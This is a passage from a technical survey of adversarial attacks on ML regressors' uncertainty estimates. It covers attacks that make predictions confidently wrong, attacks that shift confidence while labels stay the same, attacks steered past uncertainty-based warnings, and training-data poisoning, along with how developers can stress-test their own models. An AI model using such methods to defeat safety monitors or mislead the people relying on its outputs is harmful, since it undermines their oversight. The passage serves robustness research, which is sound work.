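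The attacks differ in what the attacker must know and in what counts as the worst input:

| Attack | Access needed | Norm or limit | Goal | Output attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD on squared error | Gradients | Usually L-infinity | Largest error against the original target | One or more numbers |
| Jacobian attack on images | Jacobian or gradients | L1, L2, L-infinity or a group of pixels | Largest change in output | Whole image |
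| Jacobian attack on tables | Jacobian | L1, L2 or L-infinity, scaled by input spread | Largest error against the original target | One number in the tests |
| CW-R | Gradients, or a substitute model | Smallest L2 perturbation | Raise the prediction by at least t | One number |
| IFGSM-R | Gradients, or a substitute model | L-infinity | Raise the prediction by at least t | One number |
| Steering attack with a size penalty | Gradients | L2 penalty, no fixed budget | Large squared error from a small change | Steering angle |
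| Trained attack network | Gradients during its training | Chosen norm | Largest average loss | Numbers or classes |
| Fog generator | Gradients during its training | No norm, fog should look real | Large change in output | Steering angle |
| Projected light patterns | Predictions only | What a projector can display | Make objects vanish from the scene | Depth map |

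## Attacks on the uncertainty estimate itself

The attacks in the previous section change the predicted value. An attack on the uncertainty estimate can do harm even if every prediction stays accurate, because people and machines use the estimate to decide which predictions to act on.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Ledda and colleagues illustrate the two aims with a crowd counter and a medical system. The crowd counter estimates the number of people in a video and gives a 95% interval. Police officers disregard counts with wide intervals, which can result from poor light. An overconfidence attack narrows the interval around a count that is far too low, so the officers trust it and may miss a dangerous crowd. An underconfidence attack on the medical system raises the uncertainty of correct tumour outlines, so doctors waste time rechecking them. If every output looks doubtful, people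 may stop using the system.

It is harder to tell when such an attack has succeeded, because the data contain no correct uncertainty to compare the estimate with. Ledda and colleagues therefore judge the estimate by how well it correlates with the chance of a mistake, and count an attack as successful if it breaks that correlation. Measuring the correlation requires many inputs. In regression, this test also misses attacks that shrink every standard deviation by the same factor, since this makes the prediction intervals too narrow without changing how the predictions rank by uncertainty.

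### Pulling an ensemble together

For an ensemble of M networks with predictions fₘ and average prediction f̄, the epistemic variance and its gradient are

$$U = \frac1M\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2, \qquad \nabla U = \frac2M\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)\,\nabla f_m$$

An overconfidence attack moves the input down this gradient, and an underconfidence attack moves it up. If all the networks make the same prediction, the gradient is zero and an underconfidence attack needs a random start, as an error attack does when the squared error is zero. The gradient is also zero if a small perturbation changes all the networks' predictions by the same amount.

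A linear approximation suggests that an attacker can easily make the predictions of a small ensemble agree. If three networks predict 9, 10 and 11 metres, the perturbation has to raise the first prediction by 1 metre and lower the third by 1 metre, both relative to the second. Three networks therefore give two conditions, and M networks give M − 1. The attacker can change up to a million input values in a photograph to meet these conditions, so the main obstacle is the perturbation budget.

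Experiments on classifiers gave similar results. Ledda and colleagues ran overconfidence attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255. From similar starting levels, the variance fell to about 10⁻⁶ for an ensemble of five networks but only to about 10⁻⁴ for networks with dropout. They suggest that a larger ensemble would resist better but require more computation.

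Ledda and colleagues also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, which the networks had not been trained on, and perturbed only the unfamiliar ones. Before the attack, the uncertainty estimates distinguished the unfamiliar images reasonably well. With large enough perturbations, the estimated uncertainty was higher for the familiar images than for the unfamiliar ones. They left underconfidence attacks for later work.

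### Changing the uncertainty without changing the prediction

Galil and El-Yaniv combine both aims in an attack on classifiers that leaves every predicted label as it was. A company that monitors only the accuracy of its model would notice nothing. For each image, the attack works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its predicted label.
2. If the label is correct, take an FGSM step that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, take a step that raises it.
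3. If the step changes the predicted label, halve it and try again, up to 15 times.

They measured the damage with a risk–coverage curve, which is a sparsification curve for the error rate. For the ImageNet classifier ResNet50, the average error rate along the curve rose from 7% to 46%, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. The attackers had no access to ResNet50's internals, so they computed the perturbations on ten substitute networks, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an attack with full access to another classifier, changes of at most 0.005, just over one brightness step, were enough that nearly all of the 20% of predictions it was most confident in were wrong.

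The attack depends on which labels are correct, so an attacker needs the true labels or a good substitute. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that some attackers would not care about correctness. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence whenever it approves a loan.

They also suggest a version for regression, which they did not test. It treats predictions with a loss below the median as correct and the rest as wrong. The attack then raises the ensemble variance for the accurate half and lowers it for the inaccurate half.

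A regression attack cannot keep predictions exactly unchanged the way a classifier attack keeps labels unchanged, so the attacker has to choose how much the prediction may change. Staying within that limit may weaken the attack only slightly. Suppose the gradient of the prediction is (3, 4) and the gradient of the uncertainty is (1, 0). The best small L2 perturbation of length ε follows (1, 0) and raises the uncertainty by ε. If the attacker moves along (0.8, −0.6) instead, the prediction stays the same to a first approximation, since 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, and the uncertainty still rises by 0.8ε. With a million input values, ruling out one direction would usually reduce this rise even less.

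Splitting the errors at the median is cruder. Suppose the uncertainty perfectly ranks the residuals from the earlier example, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 metres. If the attack raises the uncertainties of the two smaller errors above those of the two larger ones but keeps the order within each pair, AUSE rises from 0 to about 0.48. That is worse than the 0.32 from removing examples at random, but below the 0.67 from a complete reversal of the order. Galil and El-Yaniv say that reversing the whole order would be more natural for regression. An attacker could try this by giving each input its own target uncertainty, lower for larger errors.

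### Steering an average

Arce and colleagues designed attacks on Bayesian models for both regression and classification. The attacks require only samples from the predictive distribution, so they also work when the distribution has no closed-form formula.

Their point attack steers the average of some quantity g(x′, y) under the predictive distribution towards a target G\*. With g = y, this average is the predicted mean, but g could also be a profit that depends on y. If μ(x′) is the average, the gradient of the squared distance to the target is

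$$2\,\big(\mu(x')-G^*\big)\,\nabla\mu(x'), \qquad \nabla\mu(x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla g(x',y) + g(x',y)\,\nabla\ln p(y\mid x',w)\big]$$

The expectation has a second term because changing the input also changes how likely each target is under the model. The attacker estimates μ and ∇μ from separate samples. If both estimates used the same samples, their errors would be correlated, and the product of the two estimates would be biased.

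In Bayesian linear regression, the predicted mean is linear in the input, so an L2 attack of size ε can shift it by at most ε‖m‖, where m is the vector of posterior mean weights. Arce and colleagues tested such an attack on simulated data with true weights −1 and 2, so ‖m‖ is about 2.24 and an attack of size 0.2 should shift the prediction by at most 0.45. They report that an attack of about that size raised it from −0.5 to 1.9, a shift more than five times this limit. The attack sizes quoted for this example are probably not on the stated scale.

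### Steering the whole distribution

The distribution attack specifies the entire predictive distribution that the attacker wants. If q(y) is this target distribution and p(y | x′) is the model's, the attacker minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y\mid x')}\,dy$$

The KL divergence from the attacker's target distribution q to the model's predictive distribution p is zero when the two are identical. Only p depends on the input, so the attacker draws values of y from q and changes the input to make the model assign them a higher density. To raise only the uncertainty, the attacker can choose a q with the same mean as the original prediction and a larger variance.

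The difficulty is in the gradient. The model's density is an average over plausible models w, so for a value y drawn from q the gradient of −ln p is a ratio of two averages:

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\nabla p(y\mid x',w)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_w\big[p(y\mid x',w)\big]}$$

Replacing each average with a sample mean gives a biased result, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose half the plausible models give y a density of 0.1 and the other half 0.3. The true average is 0.2, and its inverse is 5. An attacker who draws one model and inverts its density gets 10 or 3.33, which is 6.67 on average. If the attacker instead draws two models and inverts their mean density, the result is 5.83 on average. Drawing more models brings this average closer to 5, but it stays above 5 for any finite number of models.

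Arce and colleagues remove this bias with a method called multi-level Monte Carlo. It writes the exact answer as the estimate from a small sample plus an endless series of corrections, each for doubling the sample size. In the example, the series starts with 6.67 and the first correction is −0.83. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Pick a term of the series at random, choosing the later and more expensive terms less often.
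2. Compute that term alone. For a correction, compare the estimate from the full sample with the average of the estimates from its two halves.
3. Divide the result by the probability of picking that term.

The division makes up for the terms that the attacker skipped, so the gradient is right on average. The expected amount of computation stays finite if the probabilities fall fast enough.

### Results on housing, wine and energy data

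Arce and colleagues attacked Bayesian linear regressions on three datasets, covering house values in California, ratings of white wine and the heating needs of buildings. The point attack aimed for twice the average target in the training data. The distribution attack aimed for twice the predicted mean and four times the predicted variance. Lower values mean a more successful attack:

| Dataset | L2 budget | Distance to target mean | KL divergence from target distribution |
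|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0 | 2.27 | 4.00 |
| | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.89 |
| Wine quality | 0 | 5.94 | 20.02 |
| | 0.2 | 4.07 | 11.31 |
| | 0.5 | 1.39 | 8.41 |
| Energy efficiency | 0 | 5.96 | 31.51 |
| | 0.2 | 4.94 | 24.44 |
| | 0.5 | 3.52 | 15.84 |

The point attack works. On the housing data, it also raised the root-mean-square error against the original targets from 0.80 to 2.31 at a budget of 0.2. The wine target is strange, though, because the attack aims for a rating of about 12, twice the average, when the ratings in the data only run from 3 to 8. An agency that saw a predicted rating above 10 would suspect that something was wrong.

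The KL results are weaker evidence that the attack changed the uncertainty. If the attack had moved the housing predictions exactly onto the target means without changing their variances, the remaining divergence would be 2 − ½ − ln 2, or 0.81, for Gaussians whose variances differ by a factor of four. The measured value at a budget of 0.2 is 0.82, so a shift of the mean could explain the whole improvement. At a budget of 0.5, the attacked distributions were no closer to the target, but their divergence from the original ones was 11.35, compared with 2.85 at 0.2. That is too far for a shift of the mean alone, so the variance probably changed as well, though the averages do not show by how much.

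### Why variance is hard to raise near the training data

In the Bayesian linear regression described earlier, the predictive variance is σ² + xᵀSx. The attacker can change only the second term, the epistemic variance, which nearly disappears in large datasets. Arce and colleagues therefore used just ten simulated observations to test an attack on the variance alone. Most of the perturbations pointed away from the training data, toward inputs with higher epistemic variance. For the input (0.43, 0.33), the attack did not reach its target, a distribution with the same mean and four times the variance, even with a budget of 1.

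The two inputs, the noise and the prior on each weight all have variance 1. With ten typical training points, the formula gives a predictive variance of about 1 + r²/11 at distance r from the centre. The starting point is 0.54 from the centre, so its variance is 1.03. Moving 2 units outwards raises it to 1.59. To quadruple the starting variance, the attacker has to reach a distance of about 5.8, nearly six standard deviations of either input. With 700 training points, the distance would be about 46.

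Strongly correlated inputs make the attack easier. Arce and colleagues repeated it with 1,000 observations and a correlation of about 0.98 between the inputs. Few training points lie off the line along which the two inputs vary together, so moving off that line adds about seven times as much variance as the same move would with uncorrelated inputs. They report that a budget of 2 raised the variance but also shifted the mean, which the attacker wanted to keep unchanged. The variance would increase by only about 5% according to the formula.

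This protection depends on the assumption that noise is constant. If a network has a variance output, an attacker can raise the predicted variance without moving the input outside the region of the training data. The attack only has to make a wall look like the glass or distant surfaces for which the network has learned to predict high noise. Arce and colleagues did not include such a network in their regression experiments.

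### A winery that misreports its wine

Arce and colleagues also attacked a Bayesian neural network, with one hidden layer of three neurons, that predicts wine ratings. In their scenario, a winery measures the true properties of its wine but declares slightly different ones to a rating agency. The value of a bottle grows as exp(y²/100), where y is the rating. The expected value was about 1.4 with the true properties. The winery wanted 3, and the point attack achieved this with a budget of 0.5. A value of 3 corresponds to a rating of about 10.5, which is again beyond anything in the data.

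The target of the distribution attack was twice the mean rating and four times the variance, with a budget of 0.7. The probability of a rating above 7.5 rose from nearly zero to above 0.9, and the variance also rose noticeably. This network also assumes constant noise, so the added variance must come from disagreement between plausible models. This suggests that the declared properties were far from the training data.

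The perturbations for a smaller budget of 0.3 support this, since one property went from 0.006 to −0.127. The original values all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that 0 stands for the lowest value in the data. If so, the winery would be declaring a value lower than any in the dataset, and an agency could reject it with a range check. Under an L1 budget of 0.3, the attack changed only six of the eleven properties, so an agency could start preventing manipulation by measuring those six itself.

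### Attacks with partial knowledge

An attacker rarely knows the exact model. Arce and colleagues tested how well attacks on the wine network work when the attacker computes them on a substitute. These are the distances to the target value of 3 at a budget of 0.5:

| What the attacker has | Distance to target |
|---|---|
| All the data, but a different network architecture | Almost the same as with full knowledge |
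| The seven most predictive properties | 0.43 |
| One third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The seven least predictive properties | 1.36 |

Without an attack, the value is 1.4, only 1.6 away from the target, so an attacker who has only the least predictive properties achieves little. The distribution attack also transferred well, except with those properties. However, its target doubled the mean, so this attack too could get closer to its target without changing the variance.

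An attack on the variance alone fared much worse. In the simulated linear regression, Arce and colleagues gave the attacker a different dataset from the same source and a different prior. The attacker tried to quadruple the variance while keeping the mean fixed, and failed at every budget. One likely reason is that raising the variance without changing the mean requires moving the input at right angles to the model's weights. Weights estimated from a different small dataset point in a slightly different direction, so the mean changes too. Arce and colleagues conclude that keeping a model secret offers some protection. But the attacker in this test could not query the real model, and doing so would reveal much of the missing information about it.

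### Raising and lowering compared

In their classification tests, Arce and colleagues found it easier to raise uncertainty than to lower it. They trained a Bayesian network on handwritten digits and measured the entropy of its predictions. An attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 raised the entropy for digits so much that entropy was almost useless for telling digits from unfamiliar images of letters. Lowering the entropy for letters was harder, though the same budget nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because one attack started from digits and the other from letters.

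Whether the same holds for regression is an open question. Arce and colleagues only tried to raise the variance in their regression experiments, and Ledda and colleagues lowered uncertainty only in classification and segmentation. But there is a mathematical reason to expect it for an ensemble. If each network is roughly linear near the input, the epistemic variance is an average of squares of linear functions, so it is convex. If a perturbation lowers the variance, the opposite perturbation therefore raises it by at least as much. For example, if a perturbation moves predictions of 9, 10 and 11 metres to 10, 10 and 10, the variance falls by 0.67. The opposite perturbation moves them to 8, 10 and 12, and the variance rises by 2.

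A smaller change can do more harm. In this example, the overconfidence attack removes the epistemic warning completely, while the underconfidence attack only doubles the epistemic standard deviation. Raising the variance can even help developers, for instance when they search for molecular structures that a model is unsure about.

The argument from convexity does not apply to a network that predicts a variance. Such networks often output the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive. If that logarithm is roughly linear near the input and a perturbation multiplies the variance by four, the opposite perturbation divides it by about four. Raising the variance by a given factor is therefore about as easy as lowering it by the same factor.

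### Poisoning the training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can distort a model's uncertainty estimates without changing the inputs at prediction time. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) describes attacks that steer the whole posterior distribution by deleting some observations and duplicating others. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) describes attacks that target a single property of the posterior. In a simulated linear regression, one such attack made the posterior variance of one coefficient more than ten times larger while keeping its mean close to the original. Predictions that rely heavily on that coefficient then get wider intervals.

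## What an attack reveals about an uncertainty estimate

Developers can run attacks on their own models to check whether the uncertainty estimates deserve trust. They can attack the prediction, attack the uncertainty, or look for inputs where the prediction is wrong and the uncertainty is low:

| Test | What the attack looks for | Needs the correct output? | What a failure establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
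| Error attack | A large error, whatever the uncertainty | Yes | Uncertainty does not rise with this kind of error |
| Joint attack | A large error with low uncertainty | Yes | A confident mistake exists within the budget |
| Uncertainty attack | The highest or lowest uncertainty | No | Small changes to the input can control the uncertainty |

A failure is usually more informative than a pass, because a better search might find an input that the attack missed.

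### The FGSM experiment on depth estimation

In their depth experiment, Amini and colleagues compared evidential regression with dropout and ensembles on indoor photographs of 160 by 128 pixels, keeping the training and test scans separate. All the networks predicted inverse depth, so mistaking 2 metres for 3 was about 18 times as large an error as mistaking 10 metres for 11. They then ran an error attack, using FGSM to make the predictions worse at increasing values of ε.

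The errors of all three methods increased with ε. The evidential network's epistemic uncertainty also rose, and the entropies of its predictions shifted steadily higher. One sample image illustrated the match between the locations of error and uncertainty.

Amini and colleagues made a limited claim about this result, describing the attacked photographs as an extreme case of out-of-distribution inputs. When a reviewer raised the adversarial test, they replied that further attacks were out of scope because they were not proposing a defence. They also agreed that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

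Error and uncertainty can both rise while the prediction intervals become much less reliable. For example, if a model has Gaussian errors and correct 90% intervals, an attack that triples the spread of the errors but raises the stated standard deviation by only 20% reduces coverage to about 49%. The calibration errors that Amini and colleagues report for the depth networks (0.033 for evidential regression, 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout) come from unattacked photographs, so they do not show how well calibrated the networks are under attack.

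The uncertainty may also rise just because the image looks noisy. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full ε, so the image becomes less like the training photographs as ε grows. Adding random noise of the same size can test for this, since it usually changes the predictions much less. If it raises the uncertainty as much as the attack does, the estimate is responding to the noise rather than to the prediction error.

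Later studies tested the broader claim that the evidential network's epistemic output measures uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Meinert and colleagues found that noise in the targets affects this output, and in the August 2026 benchmark the evidential network was one of the two worst methods for ranking epistemic uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Jiménez and colleagues retrained models on many synthetic datasets. Second-order methods, which predict a distribution over distributions as evidential regression does, captured only part of the variance between the retrained models and none of their bias. Missing the bias matters under attack, because a perturbation that shifts the predictions of every plausible model in the same way adds only bias. None of these results contradicts the depth curves, but they are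 reasons not to read the curves as proof that the network's epistemic output identifies its errors.

### Why passing an error attack is weak evidence

For a small L2 budget, an error attack raises the uncertainty whenever the gradients of the error and the uncertainty are less than 90 degrees apart. A rise in uncertainty under this attack therefore establishes little more than that the angle between the two gradients is below 90 degrees.

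An attacker who wants to avoid a warning can remove the part of the perturbation that raises the uncertainty. If the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the error and the uncertainty is 0.5, a perturbation of the same size still produces √(1 − 0.5²), or 87%, of the increase in error, with no rise in uncertainty to a first approximation. Even with a cosine of 0.9, 44% of the increase remains. A model could therefore pass the error attack at every ε and still make large, confident mistakes under this modified attack at the same ε.

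*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that defences often work against known attacks until stronger or better-tuned ones weaken them. The CIFAR-10 detector described earlier failed this way when an attack also lowered the variance the detector relied on.

### Searching for confident mistakes

A joint attack puts the uncertainty into the objective. If f* is the correct output and σ the stated standard deviation, the attacker can solve

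$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \big|f(x+\delta)-f^*(x+\delta)\big| - \lambda\,\sigma(x+\delta)$$

The weight λ sets how much error the attacker would give up for a lower uncertainty. The attacker could instead maximise the error divided by σ, or maximise the error while keeping σ below a threshold τ.

These objectives can lead to very different inputs. Suppose three perturbations of a photograph are possible, with these effects on a predicted distance in metres:

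| Perturbation | True error | Stated standard deviation | Error minus σ | Error divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 6.0 |

An ordinary error attack picks A, where the model reports clearly high uncertainty. Dividing the error by σ picks C, where calibration fails severely but the error is only 30 centimetres. The penalty picks B, the most dangerous case for a robot, with λ = 1, but picks A again with λ = 0.2. The threshold τ is easier to justify than a value of λ, because it can be set to the uncertainty at which the robot slows down. With τ = 1 metre, the attack picks B.

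As a joint objective, NLL mixes two kinds of failure, overconfidence and underconfidence. For a Gaussian prediction, its gradient with respect to the variance changes sign where the residual equals the standard deviation σ. An attack that maximises NLL therefore lowers the uncertainty where the residual is larger than σ and raises it where the residual is smaller. In a depth map, it may push some pixels towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence. Maximising NLL would select C in the table.

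The search can also fail because the estimate has no usable gradient. Activation coverage, for instance, looks up values in histograms, which are flat within each bin. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction in which to lower it. The tester needs a smooth approximation or a gradient-free search before treating a pass as evidence.

### Attacking the uncertainty alone

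A tester who attacks only the uncertainty does not need to know the correct output. The attack estimates the range of uncertainty values reachable within its budget. If a robot slows down when the uncertainty reaches 0.5 metres, an attacker who can lower it from 0.6 to 0.2 metres can keep the robot from slowing down.

The tester cannot tell from the range which value is right. If a perturbation moves the input away from the training data, as in the linear regressions of Arce and colleagues, a higher uncertainty is correct. A lower one could also be correct if the perturbation makes the input more familiar. To show that the estimate is wrong, the tester has to compare it with the error.

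The tester should try both directions, since resistance to one does not imply resistance to the other. In classification, for example, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) used PGD both to raise and to lower the scores of out-of-distribution detectors. One detector, ODIN, shifts each input to raise its score, which gives it some protection against attacks that also raise scores, but only when the perturbations are small. Under some attacks, adding this shift made detection worse.

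Running an error attack and an uncertainty attack separately cannot replace the joint attack. In the table above, the largest error (4 metres) and the lowest standard deviation (0.05) occur at different inputs. Their ratio is 80, but no single perturbation produces an error of more than 6 standard deviations. The ratio is only an upper limit on what a joint attack can find, and only if both separate attacks found the true extremes.

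### A sound estimate that appears to fail

Error attacks and joint attacks can both mislead if the tester compares the prediction with the original target. Take the earlier example in which the correct output is 2a − b, the model predicts 2.1a − b, and the attacker moves the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9). Suppose the uncertainty comes from the model's two weights, whose errors are independent and have a variance of 0.01 each. The variance of the prediction is then

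$$\operatorname{Var} = 0.01\,a^2 + 0.01\,b^2$$

This is a reasonable estimate, because the first weight is wrong by 0.1, exactly one standard deviation, and the second is correct. The attack changes the results as follows:

| | At (1, 1) | At (1.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0200 | 0.0202 |
| Standard deviation | 0.141 | 0.142 |
| Original-label error | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Original-label error in standard deviations | 0.7 | 2.9 |
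| True error | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| True error in standard deviations | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The attack raises the true error by only 0.01, and the stated uncertainty is adequate both before and after it. But the estimator seems badly overconfident when the error is measured against the original label. That error quadruples while the uncertainty hardly changes. It reaches 2.9 standard deviations, and a Gaussian error at least that large occurs only about 0.4% of the time. An estimator that quadrupled its uncertainty here would pass the test, but it would wrongly indicate that the prediction had become much less accurate.

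An error attack that uses the original label can also miss a failure. If the earlier model that always outputs 1 also outputs a tiny, constant uncertainty, the attack finds no failure, although the true error reaches 0.3 while the uncertainty stays tiny.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* argues that the same cause led to a larger mistake in classification. Some claims of a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness, it says, arose because the usual definition of adversarial risk counts perturbations that change the true label.

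The depth experiment avoids this problem because slight changes to the pixels do not change how far away the walls are. In other tasks, the tester has to account for the change in the correct output before comparing the error with the uncertainty.

### Large errors in a calibrated model

Even with the true error, a search for the worst input finds more standard deviations than a random test set would. A linear model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the errors in its weights, e, follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance S, exactly as the model states. The error at input x is eᵀx and the stated variance is xᵀSx. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

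$$\max_x \frac{(e^\top x)^2}{x^\top S x} = e^\top S^{-1} e$$

The right-hand side averages p, the number of weights. With 100 weights, the worst input typically has an error of about 10 standard deviations, even though the model's uncertainty is perfectly calibrated at any input chosen without knowledge of e. In the two-weight example, the right-hand side is 0.1²/0.01 = 1, so no input has a true error above one standard deviation.

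A perturbation budget limits the search and usually lowers the largest standardised error it finds. The tester still needs a reference value before calling a result evidence of poor calibration, and can get one by drawing a plausible model at random, treating it as the truth, and running the same attack. If the real attack finds much larger standardised errors than the simulated one, the stated uncertainty is probably too small. If the errors are similar, the estimate may be correct, but the model still makes confident mistakes that an attacker with enough knowledge could exploit.

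### Searching over models instead of inputs

Another kind of search keeps the input fixed and changes the model. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* proposes QUAM, which searches for adversarial models that fit the training data about as well as the original model but make a different prediction for the test input. These models are unrelated to adversarial inputs. If any exist, the training data do not justify much confidence in the original prediction.

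The method addresses a weakness of ensembles. Gradient descent tends to make networks rely first on the features most strongly correlated with the target, so separately trained networks often make predictions in the same way. For example, five depth networks might all estimate distance from how high an object appears in the picture, although a network outside the ensemble could fit the same photographs using the object's apparent size. When someone tilts the camera, the five networks may all predict the same wrong distance. Including the network that uses size would have raised the uncertainty, because its prediction would have differed from theirs.

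For regression, the appendix on QUAM assumes Gaussian noise and estimates its variance σ² from residuals on validation data. If all plausible models have the same noise variance, the epistemic uncertainty of a model with parameters w is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\Big[\big(\mu(x,w)-\mu(x,\tilde w)\big)^2\Big]$$

where μ is the predicted mean and the average runs over plausible parameters w̃. (The last line of the published derivation omits the 2, but the divergence formula it starts from includes it.)

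The differences are measured from the chosen model, not from the average of all plausible models, so the expectation equals the variance of the plausible predictions plus the squared distance between the chosen prediction and their average. The August 2026 benchmark counted this second term, the bias, as epistemic uncertainty, but an ensemble's variance leaves it out.

Suppose the chosen network predicts 10 metres with a noise variance of 1. Models with 95% of the probability also predict 10 metres, and the other 5% predict 15 metres. The average squared difference from the chosen network's prediction is 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, so U is 0.625. If we drew five models at random, all five would predict 10 metres 77% of the time, and the estimate of U would be zero.

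QUAM first searches for the dissenting models, then draws them more often than their true probability would. To correct for this, it multiplies each squared difference by the model's true probability divided by its probability of being drawn. This technique is called importance sampling. If half the draws come from each group, each draw of a dissenting model contributes 25 × 0.05/0.5 = 2.5 and the others contribute zero. The average is still 1.25, but with five draws its standard error falls from 2.4 to 0.56.

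The search itself can take the form of a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\tilde w}\ \big(\mu(x,w)-\mu(x,\tilde w)\big)^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad L(\tilde w) \le L(w) + \gamma$$

Here L is the training loss, including any penalty from the prior, and γ is how much worse the fit may get. In Bayesian linear regression with w at the best fit, the largest difference is proportional to the epistemic standard deviation. If each weight in the two-weight example has a variance of 0.01 and γ allows a joint shift of one standard deviation, the search at the input (1, 1) raises both weights by 0.071. The prediction rises by 0.141, which equals the standard deviation in the table above.

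The result is harder to interpret for a deep network, which may be flexible enough to fit every training photograph and still give almost any distance for a new one. The result then depends heavily on how the prior penalises such models. The search also cannot reveal a mistake shared by every model consistent with the data. Each new input needs its own search because the adversarial models depend on the test input. The evidence for QUAM comes mostly from image classification, and the only regression evidence comes from a toy dataset.

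The search has an advantage over adversarial inputs because it needs no target for the test input and leaves that input unchanged. There is therefore no need to distinguish original-label error from true error.

### Delta variances and a bad training example

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, connect epistemic uncertainty to a different adversary, one who adds a false example to the training data. Their estimate uses the gradient of the prediction with respect to the model's parameters:

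$$V(x) = \nabla_w f(x)^\top\, \Sigma\, \nabla_w f(x)$$

The matrix Σ describes the uncertainty in the parameters. In the two-weight example, the gradient is (a, b) and Σ has 0.01 on its diagonal, so the variance is again 0.01a² + 0.01b².

If Σ is the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the average training loss, divided by the number of examples, V also measures sensitivity to a false training example. Suppose an adversary adds an example at x with a small weight η relative to an ordinary example, and its target differs from the current prediction by d. Training on it shifts the prediction at x by about ηdV(x).

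The approximation is often reasonable even at full weight. With a noise variance of 1 and a false target 10 units too high, the approximate shift at (1, 1), where V is 0.02, is 0.2, and the exact shift after refitting is 0.196. At (3, 3), where V is 0.18, the approximate shift is 1.8 and the exact shift is 1.5. The model is more uncertain at (3, 3), and a single false example there can do more damage.

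This result does not hold for small changes in the test input. With 100 times as much training data of the same kind, both variances fall by a factor of 100, and a false training example has much less influence. But an attacker who changes a and b by 0.1 can still move the prediction by 0.31, because that shift depends on the size of the weights, not on how precisely the data determine them. A model can therefore have low epistemic variance and still be highly sensitive to its input.

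Schmitt and colleagues tested delta variances on a smaller version of the GraphCast weather model. They estimated the uncertainty of 126 quantities, such as rainfall and wind power, for each of two network architectures. Ensembles gave the best estimates on average, but delta variances came close and required about one gradient computation. The experiments used a diagonal approximation of the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian. The two matrices converge with enough data if the model is correctly specified, but for a real network the link between delta variances and false training examples is only approximate.

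### Worst-case inputs and ordinary failures

Attacks find the worst inputs, which may have little in common with the inputs that cause problems in normal use. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tested image classifiers and found that even 700,000 random perturbations per image caused far fewer mistakes than attacks of the same size, except when the allowed perturbations were large.

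To measure how isolated an attack's result is, Rossolini takes the direction of the attack, adds a shift of length κ in that direction to random noise, and rescales the result to the size of the attack. The measure is the share of these perturbations that the network misclassifies. With κ = 0 they are pure noise, and with a very large κ they match the attack. He suggests the fourth root of the number of input values as a reference, about 19 for ImageNet. These are the averages for the VGG-16 network with an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255:

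| Attack | Success rate | Share of noisy perturbations misclassified at the reference κ |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.2% | 18.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.6% |
| Rossolini's noise-based attack | 99.9% | 23.4% |

PGD succeeds most often but finds the most isolated mistakes. An uncertainty estimate that fails at these inputs might still work well under ordinary noise. Rossolini found some support for this. At κ = 5, the images most vulnerable to noise were mostly those the network classified with low confidence. Many confident predictions became vulnerable only when κ was about 50. He argues that failure under worst-case attacks is not enough reason to dismiss uncertainty estimates.

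Perturbations at the reference κ are still close to pure noise. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the cosine of the angle between a typical perturbation and the attack is only about 0.05, or roughly 87 degrees. If a depth network is linear near the input and an L2 attack changes a predicted distance by 5 metres, a perturbation at the reference κ would typically change it by about 25 centimetres, and pure noise by about 1.3 centimetres. Even a linear model would therefore show a large drop, so a low share in the table does not mean that the attack found a freak result.

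Rossolini's objection is strong against using an attack's success rate to estimate how often a model will fail. It is much weaker against using an attack to test the claim that large errors always come with high uncertainty, because one counterexample, however rare, disproves that claim. Random noise is also a poor model of many ordinary failures. A glass wall or a tilted camera changes the image in a structured way, so developers have to test those conditions directly.

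### Different tests, different rankings

An uncertainty estimate can also do well on one test and poorly on another when neither test uses an attack. In July 2026, Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on several tasks, including out-of-distribution detection and active learning, which uses the uncertainty to choose new examples to label. They also tested selective prediction, in which the model withholds its most uncertain predictions to reduce the average error of the rest, and the ranking of predictions by regret, the part of the expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid.

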